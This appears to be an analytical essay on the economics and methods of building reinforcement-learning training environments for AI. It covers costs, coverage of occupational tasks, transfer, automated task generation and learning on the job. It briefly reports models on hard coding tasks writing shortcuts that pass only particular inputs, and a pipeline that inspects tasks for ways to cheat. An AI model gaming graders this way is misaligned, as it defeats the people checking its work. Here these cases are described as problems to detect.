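| Review takes 30 minutes instead of 15 | $0.98 billion |
| The hourly wage falls to $20 | $0.98 billion |
| Review takes 40 minutes | Loss of $22 million |

A tenfold rise in the price of tasks reduces the saving by less than 4%, while an extra 25 minutes of review per hour eliminates it. Running costs matter almost as much as review time today, but they should fall. Review time will fall only if the model becomes reliable and its mistakes become easy to spot, so whether the automation saves money depends on reliability. A laboratory would do well to pay ten times as much for tasks that cut review by even five minutes an hour, because the shorter review would save employers $500 million a year.

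### Who keeps the savings

For now, sellers of environments are doing well. Wu said Halluminate was profitable, with nine employees and annualized revenue in the mid-eight figures. If that means $50 million, revenue is more than $5 million per employee, although the company also pays outside experts. Ooak's annualized revenue passed $100 million with about 30 employees.

Environment sellers may not keep these margins. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants enough vendors to make some kinds of environment interchangeable and cheap. The blogger andersonbcdefg argues in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that supplying experts instead is little safer, because if only the mathematician Terence Tao could improve a model, OpenAI would contact him directly. Shao points out that better transfer would also hurt sellers, because laboratories would need fewer examples of each kind of work. The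 strong transfer that Mechanize's founders predict could therefore shrink the market for what they sold. Ooak's chief executive instead expects demand to spread to more companies as training gets easier.

The developer that pays for the training may not keep much either. If $2 of the $10 that employers pay for each hour's computing is profit, the developer would earn $400 million a year if the whole occupation switched. But competitors can buy similar tasks, and Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. Even if the tasks are exclusive, competitors can train on the model's answers. If a rival caught up in four months, roughly the lag that Patel gives for open models, and only 5% of the work had switched by then, the developer would have earned less than $7 million on its $22 million investment. Competition would then pass most of the benefit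 to employers, and from them to their customers.

Countries that import AI services also face the question of how much of the gain goes to their suppliers. *Burning the Bridge* counts the difference between the agent's price and the cost of human work as the buyer's saving. To find the supplier's share, researchers would also need to know the supplier's costs or how it bargains with the buyer, and AI companies rarely publish either.

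A laboratory can still have good reasons to buy environments. It sells the same model to customers in many occupations, and they may leave if a rival's model is better at their work. Also, if success would bring in $400 million in a year, a $22 million purchase breaks even on average at a 5.5% chance of success. Laboratories could therefore buy environments for an occupation even if they think they will probably fail to automate it.

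## How many environments would cover the economy's tasks

The break-even case assumed that 5,000 tasks would train a model for one occupation. Nobody appears to have measured how many tasks one occupation would require, or all of them together. An estimate needs a list of the work people do, which is easy to find. It also needs the number of practice tasks for each item on the list and a measure of how much training on one item helps with others, which are harder to find.

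### Counting the work

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database describes what people do in each occupation. The current release, from August 2026, has 1,016 occupational titles and detailed data on 923 of them. It breaks their work into 18,838 short task statements, or about 20 per occupation. One of the statements for accountants is "prepare adjusting journal entries".

Many statements describe physical work, which a simulated office can't teach. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had a language model judge whether each of 17,951 statements from an earlier release requires substantial physical work. The model judged that 43.9% do, including every statement for dishwashers and stonemasons. They repeated the exercise with two other models, and any two of the three agreed on about 94% to 95% of statements. If the same share applies to the current release, about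 10,600 of its statements don't require substantial physical work.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, counted more narrowly, including only the 5,806 statements, in 743 occupations, that involve using a computer. So even the size of the list varies by a factor of nearly two, depending on what counts as work that a model could do.

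### What $1 billion or 10,000 years would provide

One way to estimate coverage is to start from a budget. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments in a year. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, that would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks.

Another way is to start from computing. Barnett and colleagues put the practice needed for RL's GPT-3 moment at about 10,000 years of human work, done without a break. That is 87.6 million hours, or about 11 million tasks of eight hours each. Spreading the tasks evenly over the list gives:

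| Statements to cover | Tasks per statement, $1 billion at $2,000 each | Tasks per statement, $1 billion at $200 each | Eight-hour tasks per statement, 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18,838 | 27 | 265 | 581 |
| About 10,600 without physical work | 47 | 472 | 1,033 |
| 5,806 that involve a computer | 86 | 861 | 1,886 |

The budget figures leave out the cost of the copied software, so they are somewhat optimistic. If each copy supports 300 tasks, 500,000 tasks need about 1,700 copies. A good imitation of Slack costs $300,000, and at that price the copies would add another $500 million. If the copies were of simple websites at $20,000 each, they would add only $33 million.

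Having people write eleven million eight-hour tasks would also cost far more than $1 billion. At Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, paying an expert to produce a reference solution by doing each task once would cost $9.7 billion. This cost is one reason Mechanize's founders wanted to generate tasks from existing software.

A large number of tasks doesn't guarantee broad coverage, because a program can generate a million puzzles of one kind that cover very little of the economy. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model whose developers had 147 environments with a total of 2,201,439 tasks. That would be 117 tasks for every statement in the O*NET database, well within the range that $1 billion would buy. But the environments they built themselves mainly covered quantitative finance, scientific research and machine learning, with a smaller group of simulations and office tasks added to improve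 generalization.

The developers also used only 30,509 of those tasks, about 1.4%. They chose tasks based on how much the model was learning from them. Making the environments usable for training also took significant work. For their model, the number of suitable tasks mattered more than the total number.

### How transfer changes the total

Neither calculation shows how many tasks a model needs to practice on. That depends on how much easier each new kind of work becomes after practice on the others, and Patel and Mechanize's founders disagree about this.

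Suppose a model needs 1,000 tasks to learn the first statement. Each time the number of statements it has learned doubles, the next one takes a fixed percentage less practice. If that saving is *s*, written as a fraction, then

tasks for the nth statement = 1,000 × n^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − s)

With a saving of 20%, the 1,024th statement comes after ten doublings and needs 1,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or 107 tasks. Adding up all 10,600 non-physical statements gives these totals:

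| Saving with each doubling | Total tasks | Cost at $200–$2,000 per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 million | $2.1–21 billion |
| 10% | 3.1 million | $610 million–$6.1 billion |
| 20% | 790,000 | $160 million–$1.6 billion |
| 30% | 184,000 | $37–370 million |
| 50% | 9,800 | $2–20 million |

Going from no transfer to a 30% saving cuts the total by a factor of 58, a much larger effect than that of the tenfold range in prices or the twofold range in the number of statements. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion is not enough with a 20% saving but is more than enough with a 30% saving.

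The percentages are invented. Experiments like the one by Zeng and colleagues test models in new environments without any practice there, so they don't measure how much earlier training reduces the practice a model needs. To measure that, researchers would have to count how many practice tasks a model needs to master a new environment after learning 10, 100 or 1,000 others.

The starting figure of 1,000 tasks per statement is also a guess, and every total is proportional to it. In Surge's simulated support desk, training on 1,000 tasks raised an open model's pass rate to only 36.8%, so the number needed could be much higher. At 100,000 tasks per statement and no transfer, the most expensive case would cost $2.1 trillion. A stronger model might already have most of the knowledge it needs and require far fewer tasks.

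Transfer is also unlikely to be as even as in the formula. Practice at bookkeeping should help a lot with payroll but very little with designing a bridge. A developer could therefore buy tasks for only a few occupations in each group of similar ones, but it would have to know which occupations are similar for a model. The wide variation that Xi and colleagues found between their five environments suggests that this is hard to predict.

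### Why one statement can require many tasks

The work involved in "Prepare adjusting journal entries" varies from company to company and month to month. A construction company may record income as a project advances, while a shop records it at the time of sale. One company uses SAP and another uses QuickBooks. Some months include a disputed invoice or a lease that changed halfway through. Five accounting programs, four kinds of business and ten kinds of complication would make 200 combinations. At the low price, the $1 billion budget buys 472 tasks per non-physical statement, which would cover each combination about twice, but at the high price it buys 47, which would cover fewer than a quarter of them.

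The O*NET database lists 31,821 examples of software used in particular occupations, or about 34 per occupation. Transfer could again reduce the number of environments needed, because a model that learns to handle unfamiliar programs doesn't need separate practice with each one. But companies also have internal programs that no public list includes.

The same task statement can describe different work in different jobs. Tomei and Klein Teeselink give the example of drafting correspondence, which is routine for a legal secretary but can involve high-stakes strategy for a chief executive. Their model scored task statements on eight qualities that affect how easily work can be turned into RL practice. The two lowest-scoring qualities were the uniformity of the work and how easily a grader can check the result.

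Rare cases are a particular problem, as they have been for self-driving cars. If a builder samples tasks at random from ordinary work, the chance that a set of *k* tasks includes a case with frequency *f* is

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If a complication comes up in one of every 1,000 tasks, a set of 47 tasks has a 4.6% chance of including it, and a set of 472 has a 38% chance. Builders can add rare cases deliberately, but only the ones they think of. An accountant with 20 years' experience will remember many rare cases but may not think to mention the ones she handles by habit.

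Much of this tacit knowledge is specific to a workplace. The accountant may know that one branch always reports its figures late, or that a certain manager says "approximately" when he hasn't checked a number. A model trained in fictional companies may learn to look for such details, but it would still have to discover the real ones at each new employer.

Work also changes after a builder finishes an environment. O*NET staff keep a file of 338 new and revised task statements for future data collection, which is less than 2% of the current list. The statements change slowly because they are general. The software, forms and regulations involved in the work can change every year without anyone needing to reword "prepare adjusting journal entries".

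### Jobs as more than bundles of tasks

Even training on every task on the list might not produce a model that can do a job. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, predicted that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and project managers. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that forecasts like this don't imply that the jobs will disappear.

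In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Steve Newman, one of the programmers behind what became Google Docs, explains part of the gap. When he finishes one piece of a large software project, he has the code and a slightly better understanding of the problem. He may have found a way to test something, or a small reason to doubt the overall design. Twenty such reasons may make him rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each piece and then loses its memory, no agent accumulates those reasons.

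Newman thinks the habits that worked when he built the first version of Google Docs would often have got in the way at his next company, Scalyr. He and two friends built that version in about four months, keeping the entire system in their heads and fixing problems as they came up. Scalyr spent roughly 100 person-years on a system for analysing the records that web applications produce. There he had to look over a month of breakdowns and find one change that would prevent a whole category of them. After Scalyr's largest customer left, the team spent months working out a new strategy and years carrying it out.

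Two projects by one engineer are weak evidence for a general rule, and many jobs involve nothing like Scalyr. A payroll clerk's month is much closer to a list of tasks. A reader who works on language models replied to Newman that research projects there typically last three to four months, and that even major ones rarely take more than nine and are easy to divide up. If so, AI research might be easier to automate than large-scale software engineering.

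A developer could respond by making the whole project the training task, but that would use up practice time quickly. The 87.6 million hours in the 10,000-year estimate would cover 11 million eight-hour tasks, but only 43,800 one-person-year projects, or 438 projects the size of Scalyr. Each project would also need a grader that could distinguish a good strategy from a lucky one.

A list of tasks also leaves out collaboration. METR (2026) cautions that all the tasks in the suite it uses to measure time horizons are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts months involves other people. It asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the job completely independently. The results don't show which, because the suite has no tasks that involve other people.

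### How concentrated the wage bill is

The estimates so far treat every statement as equally valuable, but a developer could cover the most valuable tasks first. If a small number of common tasks account for most of what employers pay, doing so could automate a large share of the economy's work and leave the rare and local cases to people.

Wages are fairly concentrated. The average US job paid $69,770 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which covers about 830 occupations. Wagedex's *Average Salary in the U.S*, which republishes the bureau's data, gives a total of 155.5 million jobs. Multiplying the two gives a wage bill of about $10.8 trillion. The 44 occupations in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, earn $3 trillion a year. They are about 5% of occupations and receive about 28% of wages. (OpenAI used wages from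 May 2024, so the share is approximate.)

To choose these occupations, OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and looked for the occupations with the largest total payrolls in each. An occupation qualified only if at least 60% of its work was digital, with tasks weighted by importance, relevance and frequency.

OpenAI counts 1,470 O*NET statements, apparently the total for these 44 occupations. At 1,000 tasks per statement and with no transfer, covering them would take 1.47 million tasks and cost $290 million to $2.9 billion. Even the higher figure is about 0.1% of what workers in these occupations earn in a year. This is a strong argument for buying environments, and it doesn't depend on the optimistic assumptions about transfer required to cover the whole economy.

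Employment figures are less useful to a developer because many of the largest occupations are physical. In Wagedex's *Largest Occupations by Employment*, each of the top 50 employs at least 754,500 people, so together they hold more than a quarter of all jobs. The largest, home health and personal care aides, has 4.3 million workers.

Some of the best-paid common work is also hard to break down into a list of tasks. General and operations managers are one of the largest occupations and earn $134,940 on average, nearly three times as much as customer service representatives, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025*. Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that executives' work was the least suited to RL of any seniority group, and mid-level staff's work was the most suited. Suitability peaked in the eighth of ten wage bands. Their scores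 are a language model's judgments about job descriptions, so they show where environments look feasible, which may differ from where training would succeed.

The wage data also cover only whole occupations, so they don't show how much employers pay for journal entries and how much for disputes with auditors. Suppose a quarter of an accountant's tasks took up 70% of her week. A developer could target 70% of her hours with a quarter of the training, which would be a very good business. But employers would still need accountants for the remaining 30%, including any case that only looks routine at first. Having most hours concentrated in a few tasks therefore helps much more with automating hours than with broad job automation.

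### What GDPval covers

GDPval is one of the broadest tests of office work, but it samples only a small part of that work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The 220 tasks that OpenAI published touch 208 of the 1,470 statements, or 14%. Their coverage of broader categories is higher, at 26 of the 41 general work activities in the O*NET database.

How much work a developer thinks it has covered depends on how finely it divides that work. Wang and colleagues compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents and found that GDPval had the highest coverage, at 47.8% of work domains, or 11 of 23 broad job families. All 43 benchmarks together covered 13 families. A family can count as covered, however, when only a few of its tasks appear.

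Most of the tasks in those benchmarks involve programming and related work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that management is 88% digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples they classified were management tasks. They estimate that law is 70% digital, and it made up 0.3% of the examples. They suspect that benchmark builders prefer work with clear instructions and easily checked answers. Suppliers of training environments have the same reasons to prefer such work, although a benchmark survey can't show what laboratories have bought privately.

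OpenAI left out physical work and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, private personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. Many of these also make a statement expand into hundreds of variants. Reviewers considered 89% of the tasks well specified. In one experiment, OpenAI shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5's results got worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

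Newer tests are slowly covering more occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks made by Snorkel AI that adds 36 occupations, bringing the total to 80. The new tasks take an expert a median of four hours and come with a median of six reference files, compared with one for GDPval's public tasks. The set has just over two tasks for each added occupation, so it can show whether a model fails at a purchasing manager's work, but two successes would be weak evidence that the model could do the job.

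## Whether models can build the environments themselves

Having an expert solve each of 11 million day-long tasks once would cost about $9.7 billion. If models could write the tasks, the simulated software and the graders, a laboratory could cover far more of the economy for the same money and would no longer be limited by what it could buy from suppliers. That would be bad for the suppliers, but practice in enough environments might still lead to broad job automation, with laboratories generating most of the environments instead of buying them.

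### From a web search to a graded task

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of DeepSeek's open models, describes a pipeline that builds an environment from little more than the name of an activity, such as planning a trip. An agent searches the web for hotels, restaurants and attractions and stores what it finds in a database. It then writes tools for querying it, such as a function that lists every hotel in a city. The database and the tools make up the environment.

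Next, the agent writes an easy task, a program that solves it and a grader. It makes the task harder in rounds, adding tools when it needs them. In the published example, a traveller wants a three-day itinerary that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel room on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants need at least four stars, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan.

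The solution program can use only the tools and ordinary logic. It can't read the database directly, so if it passes, a model with the same tools could also complete the task. If it fails, the agent rewrites the solution or the grader until the solution passes.

Finally, DeepSeek keeps only the tasks that its model solves at least once in 100 attempts. This removes impossible tasks, but also many of the hardest valid ones. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being kept, and one it solves 0.1% of the time has about a 10% chance. The filter left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

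Training on these tasks alone improved the model on three tests of tool use in environments it had never practised in, while training on only coding and web search did not. This is good evidence that training in generated environments can transfer to new ones. But generated environments supplied only about 5% of the roughly 85,000 tasks that DeepSeek used for its agents. The rest involved real tools, such as search engines and public code.

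### What generated tasks cost and how many survive

*EnvScaler* describes a pipeline that builds environments for about $1 each, with three-quarters of that spent on testing. One agent makes 100 calls to each new environment without seeing its code, including deliberate mistakes such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another reads the code and judges whether the environment responded correctly. The pipeline discards environments that fail more than 15% of the calls. An environment that only just passed could still be poor for training. If its errors were spread evenly, a 15-step task would avoid all of them only 9% of the time.

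In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) planted bugs in 128 public Python projects and used the projects' existing tests as graders. They kept a bug only if it broke a test that had previously passed. Some bugs came from a language model and others from simple rules, such as deleting a condition. The work took about 20 hours of one researcher's time and cost $1,360, or roughly 3 cents per task. That sum paid for written descriptions of only 10,000 of the 50,137 bugs.

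*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended environment generation to office work in 612 occupations. In one task, a model has to compare four suppliers of shipping cartons over three years. The pipeline works backwards from the finished comparison to the prices and forecasts it requires, then finds or invents files that contain them. An agent attempts the task and reports anything that makes it impossible. In this case, one supplier's quotation omitted who pays for freight, so another agent added a charge of 15 cents per carton and left the comparison to the model.

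| Project | Tasks produced | Check, and share surviving where known | Cost | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 4,417 | Solved at least once in 100 attempts | Not given | Higher scores on three tool-use tests |
| *EnvScaler* | About 7,000, in 191 environments | Environment handles 85% of test calls correctly | $1 per environment and $0.06 per task | 8B model: 28.9% to 41.9% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks |
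| Yang and colleagues | 50,137 | Bug breaks a working test: 50.1% | $1,360 in total | 32B model: 6.8% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Zeng and colleagues | 112,686 | No fault that blocks completion: about 94% of initial ideas | 11.7 million tokens per attempted task | 35B model: 879 to 1,565 points on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval |

At the average price per token in *EnvScaler*, 11.7 million tokens would cost about $6.50. Model prices vary, but this is about a thirtieth of the $200 that buyers pay for a cheap human-made task.

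Much of the improvement in the table came from imitating stronger models, which makes it less impressive. Yang and colleagues trained their model on 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used no RL. Zeng and colleagues also used only imitation. When they replaced their teacher model with a weaker one on the same 30,000 tasks, the student's score fell by 235 points. None of their three trained models matched the teacher. Generated tasks can evidently help a weak model catch up with a strong one, but a laboratory that has the strongest model has no better one to imitate.

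Evidence from RL alone is more limited. In *EnvScaler*, RL alone raised an 8B model's scores on three tool-use tests by between 3 and 9 points, but it barely helped a 1.7B model on two of them. Outside teams disagreed about whether the project's fully trained 8B model had improved at calling functions.

The gains from adding tasks also shrink as the number of tasks grows. The first 5,000 tasks in *WorkFactory* raised the 35B model's score by 447 points, while increasing the number from 75,000 to 110,000 added only 13. By then the model was approaching its teacher's score, so the teacher's ability, rather than the tasks, may have limited further gains.

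The source of the tasks seems to matter more than their number. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) raised a 30B model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22% to 64% using tasks that agents had built from real projects. It also found that a much smaller set of real repairs trained a slightly better model than the SWE-smith tasks did. The largest collections can be the least realistic. *SynthTools* (2025) contains 79,925 tasks in 6,800 environments, but a language model simulates the software in them, and its responses can contradict each other from one call to the next.

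### Training a model to write tasks

By September 2026, DeepSeek was using RL to make its model better at creating tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek rewarded the model for tasks that were difficult and free of serious faults, but that the model's ability was still "far from perfect".

For coding, one agent chooses a starting point in a real project and decides what a solution must achieve. Another sets up the software and removes anything that would give away the answer. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts, looking for flaws in the task and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through the checks again.

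DeepSeek used standard training algorithms for this model and credits better data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from the later stages of training. This is the company's own assessment, but it strongly supports Mechanize's view that developers need better data more than better algorithms. It supports the case for buying that data much less, since DeepSeek's automated pipelines produced most of it.

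Other developers are also starting to use models to build environments. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a model that helps build its own coding environments, and a method for turning working environments into new tasks by planting faults or rewriting the assignment. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that models would gradually become more useful for building environments.

### Mechanize's prediction a year later

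In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year laboratories would prefer a few expensive, hand-made tasks to many generated ones. They expected generated tasks to be less varied and to give weaker training signals. They also expected the best suppliers to employ full-time experts who spent months learning a subject and writing tasks for it.

The founders were partly right about demand for skilled work. Laboratories kept paying for human expertise, as Mercor's sales and Google's deal with Mechanize show, but most tasks still sold for less than the few thousand dollars the founders had predicted. They were wrong about at least one leading developer's choice of method, because DeepSeek increased its effort on generation. DeepSeek may not be typical, because American laboratories have more money to spend on experts and publish little about how they make their tasks.

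The founders' reasoning has held up better than their forecast. They were right that poor tasks waste expensive computing, but that is a reason to want good tasks, whether people or models make them. They assumed that good tasks would require a great deal of human labour. The newer pipelines instead use computing to attempt, inspect and repair tasks, which costs little compared with a week of an engineer's time.

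### Writing tasks that the model can't yet solve

A model that writes its own practice tasks may be able to teach itself more than it already knows, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Suppose the trip database has 20 cities, each with 10 hotels, 20 restaurants and 10 attractions. There are about 4 × 10¹⁷ possible three-day itineraries, but a program can check any one of them with a few dozen lookups. The DeepSeek model that generated such tasks solved 12% of a sample on its first attempt, and GPT-5 solved 62%.

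Planting a bug works because the generator already has the answer from making the change, while the model being trained has to find it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in only 36% of its attempts at the SWE-smith tasks.

Existing software can also provide a grader for very difficult work. *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, a Berkeley thesis, describes automatically generated checks that helped models translate a large library from C into Rust, a safer programming language. The checks compared the two versions on millions of inputs. On the hardest coding tasks, though, models failed even with strong environments and graders. Some wrote shortcuts that worked only for particular inputs.

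Much office work lacks this advantage. To judge whether an accountant treated a disputed invoice correctly, a grader may need to know as much as the accountant. A generator also won't include a complication it has never encountered. And because DeepSeek drops tasks that its model never solves, the model can't train on work far beyond its current ability. It has to improve first, then generate harder tasks.

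### Mistakes shared by the task and the grader

When one model writes both the solution and the grader, the solution can pass even if both are wrong. If the agent misreads the 350-yuan limit as applying to lunch and dinner separately, its solution might spend 300 yuan on each meal. Its grader would pass it, and a model trained on this task would learn to overspend.

A checker helps only if it catches mistakes that the generator misses. If the generator gets 10% of its tasks wrong and the checker misses one in ten of those errors, 1% of the tasks stay wrong, but all 10% stay wrong if the checker always makes the same errors. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reduces this risk by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 build the environments and having models from other developers attempt the tasks. Tests that programmers wrote for real software are even more independent of the generator.

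In *WorkFactory*, better planning and repairs reduced the share of tasks with contradictory files from 32.8% to 4.8%. But the same model built the tasks and looked for these faults, so the figures would leave out any it couldn't recognize. The pipeline also repairs only faults that make a task impossible, so smaller errors can remain. Imitation training doesn't need a grader for each task, so these results don't show whether the tasks could support RL, where a faulty grader would reward bad work.

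Human-made tasks have many faults too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) collected about 200 tasks from more than 50 of the company's engineers and kept only 30 after quality checks. Those tasks were for a test, which calls for higher standards than training, but they show that tasks still need checking when people are paid to write them.

### Knowledge that isn't on the web

Generators work best where their source material is public. The web data in *Agent-World* is more realistic than invented records, but a company's approval rules and records of old disputes are rarely online. *EnvScaler* acknowledges that the business rules a model invents may differ from those of real systems.

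DeepSeek gets some of this material from employees and outside partners, who can choose to send back records of their daily work with its model. Its pipeline builds imitations of the tools they used and turns the model's failures into practice tasks. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which covers semiconductor engineering, also starts with real work scenarios that experts have reviewed. With these approaches, people supply and check examples instead of writing every task.

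Laboratories may therefore buy fewer finished tasks and more raw material, such as company records. Ooak, the startup that turns these records into environments, pays up to $1 million to license a set. At that price, the licence adds $100 to the cost of each task if a generator can make 10,000 useful tasks from the set, but $10,000 if it can make only 100. In the second case, a task would cost more than almost any that suppliers sell today.

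Records from one company also won't cover the next employer's habits. A model could perhaps build simulations from the new employer's records once it starts work there, but those simulations would still leave out any habits nobody wrote down.

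## Learning on the job as the alternative route

A new employee picks up unwritten habits by working with the people who have them. An accountant who joins a construction company might learn in her first months that the payment system creates a duplicate record whenever a supplier changes its address, that the site manager answers his phone but not his email, and that the auditors objected to last year's treatment of equipment leases. She would also find out which mistakes she keeps making. No seller of reinforcement learning environments could have known these things in advance.

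AI laboratories now send people to learn some of this. In May 2026, OpenAI launched a company with more than $4 billion behind it, whose engineers work inside a customer's business until the AI works in daily use, according to *The AI Race Is No Longer About Better Models* (Nuthalapati, 2026). Customers' records are often messy. The same client may appear three times under slightly different names, and each department may keep its own version of the facts.

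In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues that models should learn on the job themselves. He estimates that laboratories use 30–50% of their computing to serve customers, which does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet a model can learn what happens inside organizations, and which mistakes it makes there, only when people use it. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but never an internship. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

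### Context, notes and weights

A model's context is the text it can draw on during a session, including its own earlier work. In-context learning means using this text without changing the model's weights. People who expect this to be enough for learning a job point out that many employees take six months to become productive. If six months of work fit into the context, the model might not need to update its weights.

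For every token in its context, a model stores a set of numbers that it consults when producing later tokens. Patel compares this storage with what training leaves behind, using Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. The model has 80 layers, and each stores 2,048 numbers per token:

context: 80 × 2,048 × 16 bits ≈ 2.6 million bits per token

training: 70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

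The ratio is about 35 million, as Patel says, but it compares storage space, not how much the model learns. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17 bits of new information, however much space the model uses to store it. By that measure, the gap is at most about 230-fold. Context still preserves far more detail than training does, but it uses memory very inefficiently.

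At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, an employee hears and reads about 2 million words in 1,000 hours of work. Counting one token per word, Llama 3 would need about 640 gigabytes to hold them. A recording of the employee's screen over the same hours, at a million tokens an hour, would need 320 terabytes. Newer designs compress this storage, and Patel doesn't think memory is the main obstacle.

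Reading is also expensive. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that at Cursor, which makes a code editor, the text that coding agents read accounts for close to 70% of their cost. Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 to read text, so reading a 2-million-token history would cost $10 each time, unless the provider had kept the processed version in memory.

Models also tend to get worse as the context grows. Amodei told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than customers use. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones.

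A much cheaper method is for the model to write a lesson to a file and read it in a later session. Shivam reports in *Chatbots to always-on AI* that OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, and Meta's Muse both carry information from one session to another. This requires only saved text. The agent in *Synergy* (2026) keeps records of past work, infers from the conversation how well each piece went, and gives less weight to uncertain feedback.

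Patel doubts that notes can teach a skill. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another beginner. His objection is good for skills that take practice but weaker for facts. Much of what the accountant learned was facts that fit in one line, such as "The site manager answers his phone."

Updating a model's weights could turn experience into better judgment without filling up the context. But it usually takes a lot of data and can damage the model's other abilities.

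| Method | Memory cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | About 320 kilobytes per token in Llama 3 70B | Expensive, less reliable as it grows, and lost when the session ends |
| Written notes | A few bytes per token on disk, plus the context cost of the notes the model reads | Poor at conveying skill, and the model has to find the right note |
| Updated weights | None extra for a shared model, or 140 gigabytes for each full copy of Llama 3 70B | Needs a lot of data and can overwrite earlier learning |

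### Models that already learn from users

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In a simplified version of its training, the model scores 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

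0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor updates the model, releases it to users and uses their reactions to update it again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, long enough for 25 to 33 million requests.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The main improvement was that the model interrupted them less often with bad ones.

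Nearly every programmer wants fewer bad suggestions, so Cursor can pool all its users' reactions to train a model on a single objective. A single company produces far less data about its own habits. If 50 programmers each made 1,000 requests a day, they would need at least 500 days to produce as much data as Cursor uses in one training cycle. Cursor may not need that much data for each update, but Patel knows of no successful product that learns different things for different users by updating its weights online.

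Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent, in 2026. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe updating it as often as every five hours, using billions of tokens of usage data. They first train Composer in simulated coding environments, but find it much easier to simulate a computer than the person directing the agent. In a test with users, Composer's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often after the updates, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, and the signal is so noisy that each update needs a great deal of data.

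Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory already retrains open models on feedback from clients' own applications. Its clients include Harvey, which uses the platform to teach models to analyze contracts. Harvey serves many law firms, so its model may still learn from their pooled feedback rather than from a single firm's.

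### How a model can be its own teacher

Most work sessions don't end with a score that RL could use. One alternative is on-policy self-distillation, which trains the model to act as it would have if it had already known what it learned during the session. A developer could also train the model to predict the whole transcript, but, as Patel points out, people don't get better at a job by remembering every day word for word.

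In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's predictions. Here, the same model plays both parts, but only the teacher sees the extra information. "On-policy" means that the student trains on its own attempts. With an expense claim, it could work like this:

1. The student fills in the claim and enters the hotel tax under account code 6200.
2. A reviewer replies that this company uses code 6215.
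3. The teacher gets the original instruction and the reviewer's reply. It doesn't write a new claim. It calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token in the student's attempt.
4. The training program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The updated student handles later claims without seeing the reply.

The credit for each possible token is

credit = ln(probability with the reply / probability without it)

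Suppose the student gave 6200 a 60% probability and the teacher gives it 5%. The credit for 6200 is then −2.5. If the probability of 6215 rises from 10% under the student to 85% under the teacher, its credit is +2.1. The hotel's name is equally likely under both, so its credit is zero. GRPO would instead give every token in the failed claim the same penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming problems by showing the teacher error messages. An 8B model trained this way reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The method can also learn when every attempt in a group fails, because the error messages still show what went wrong.

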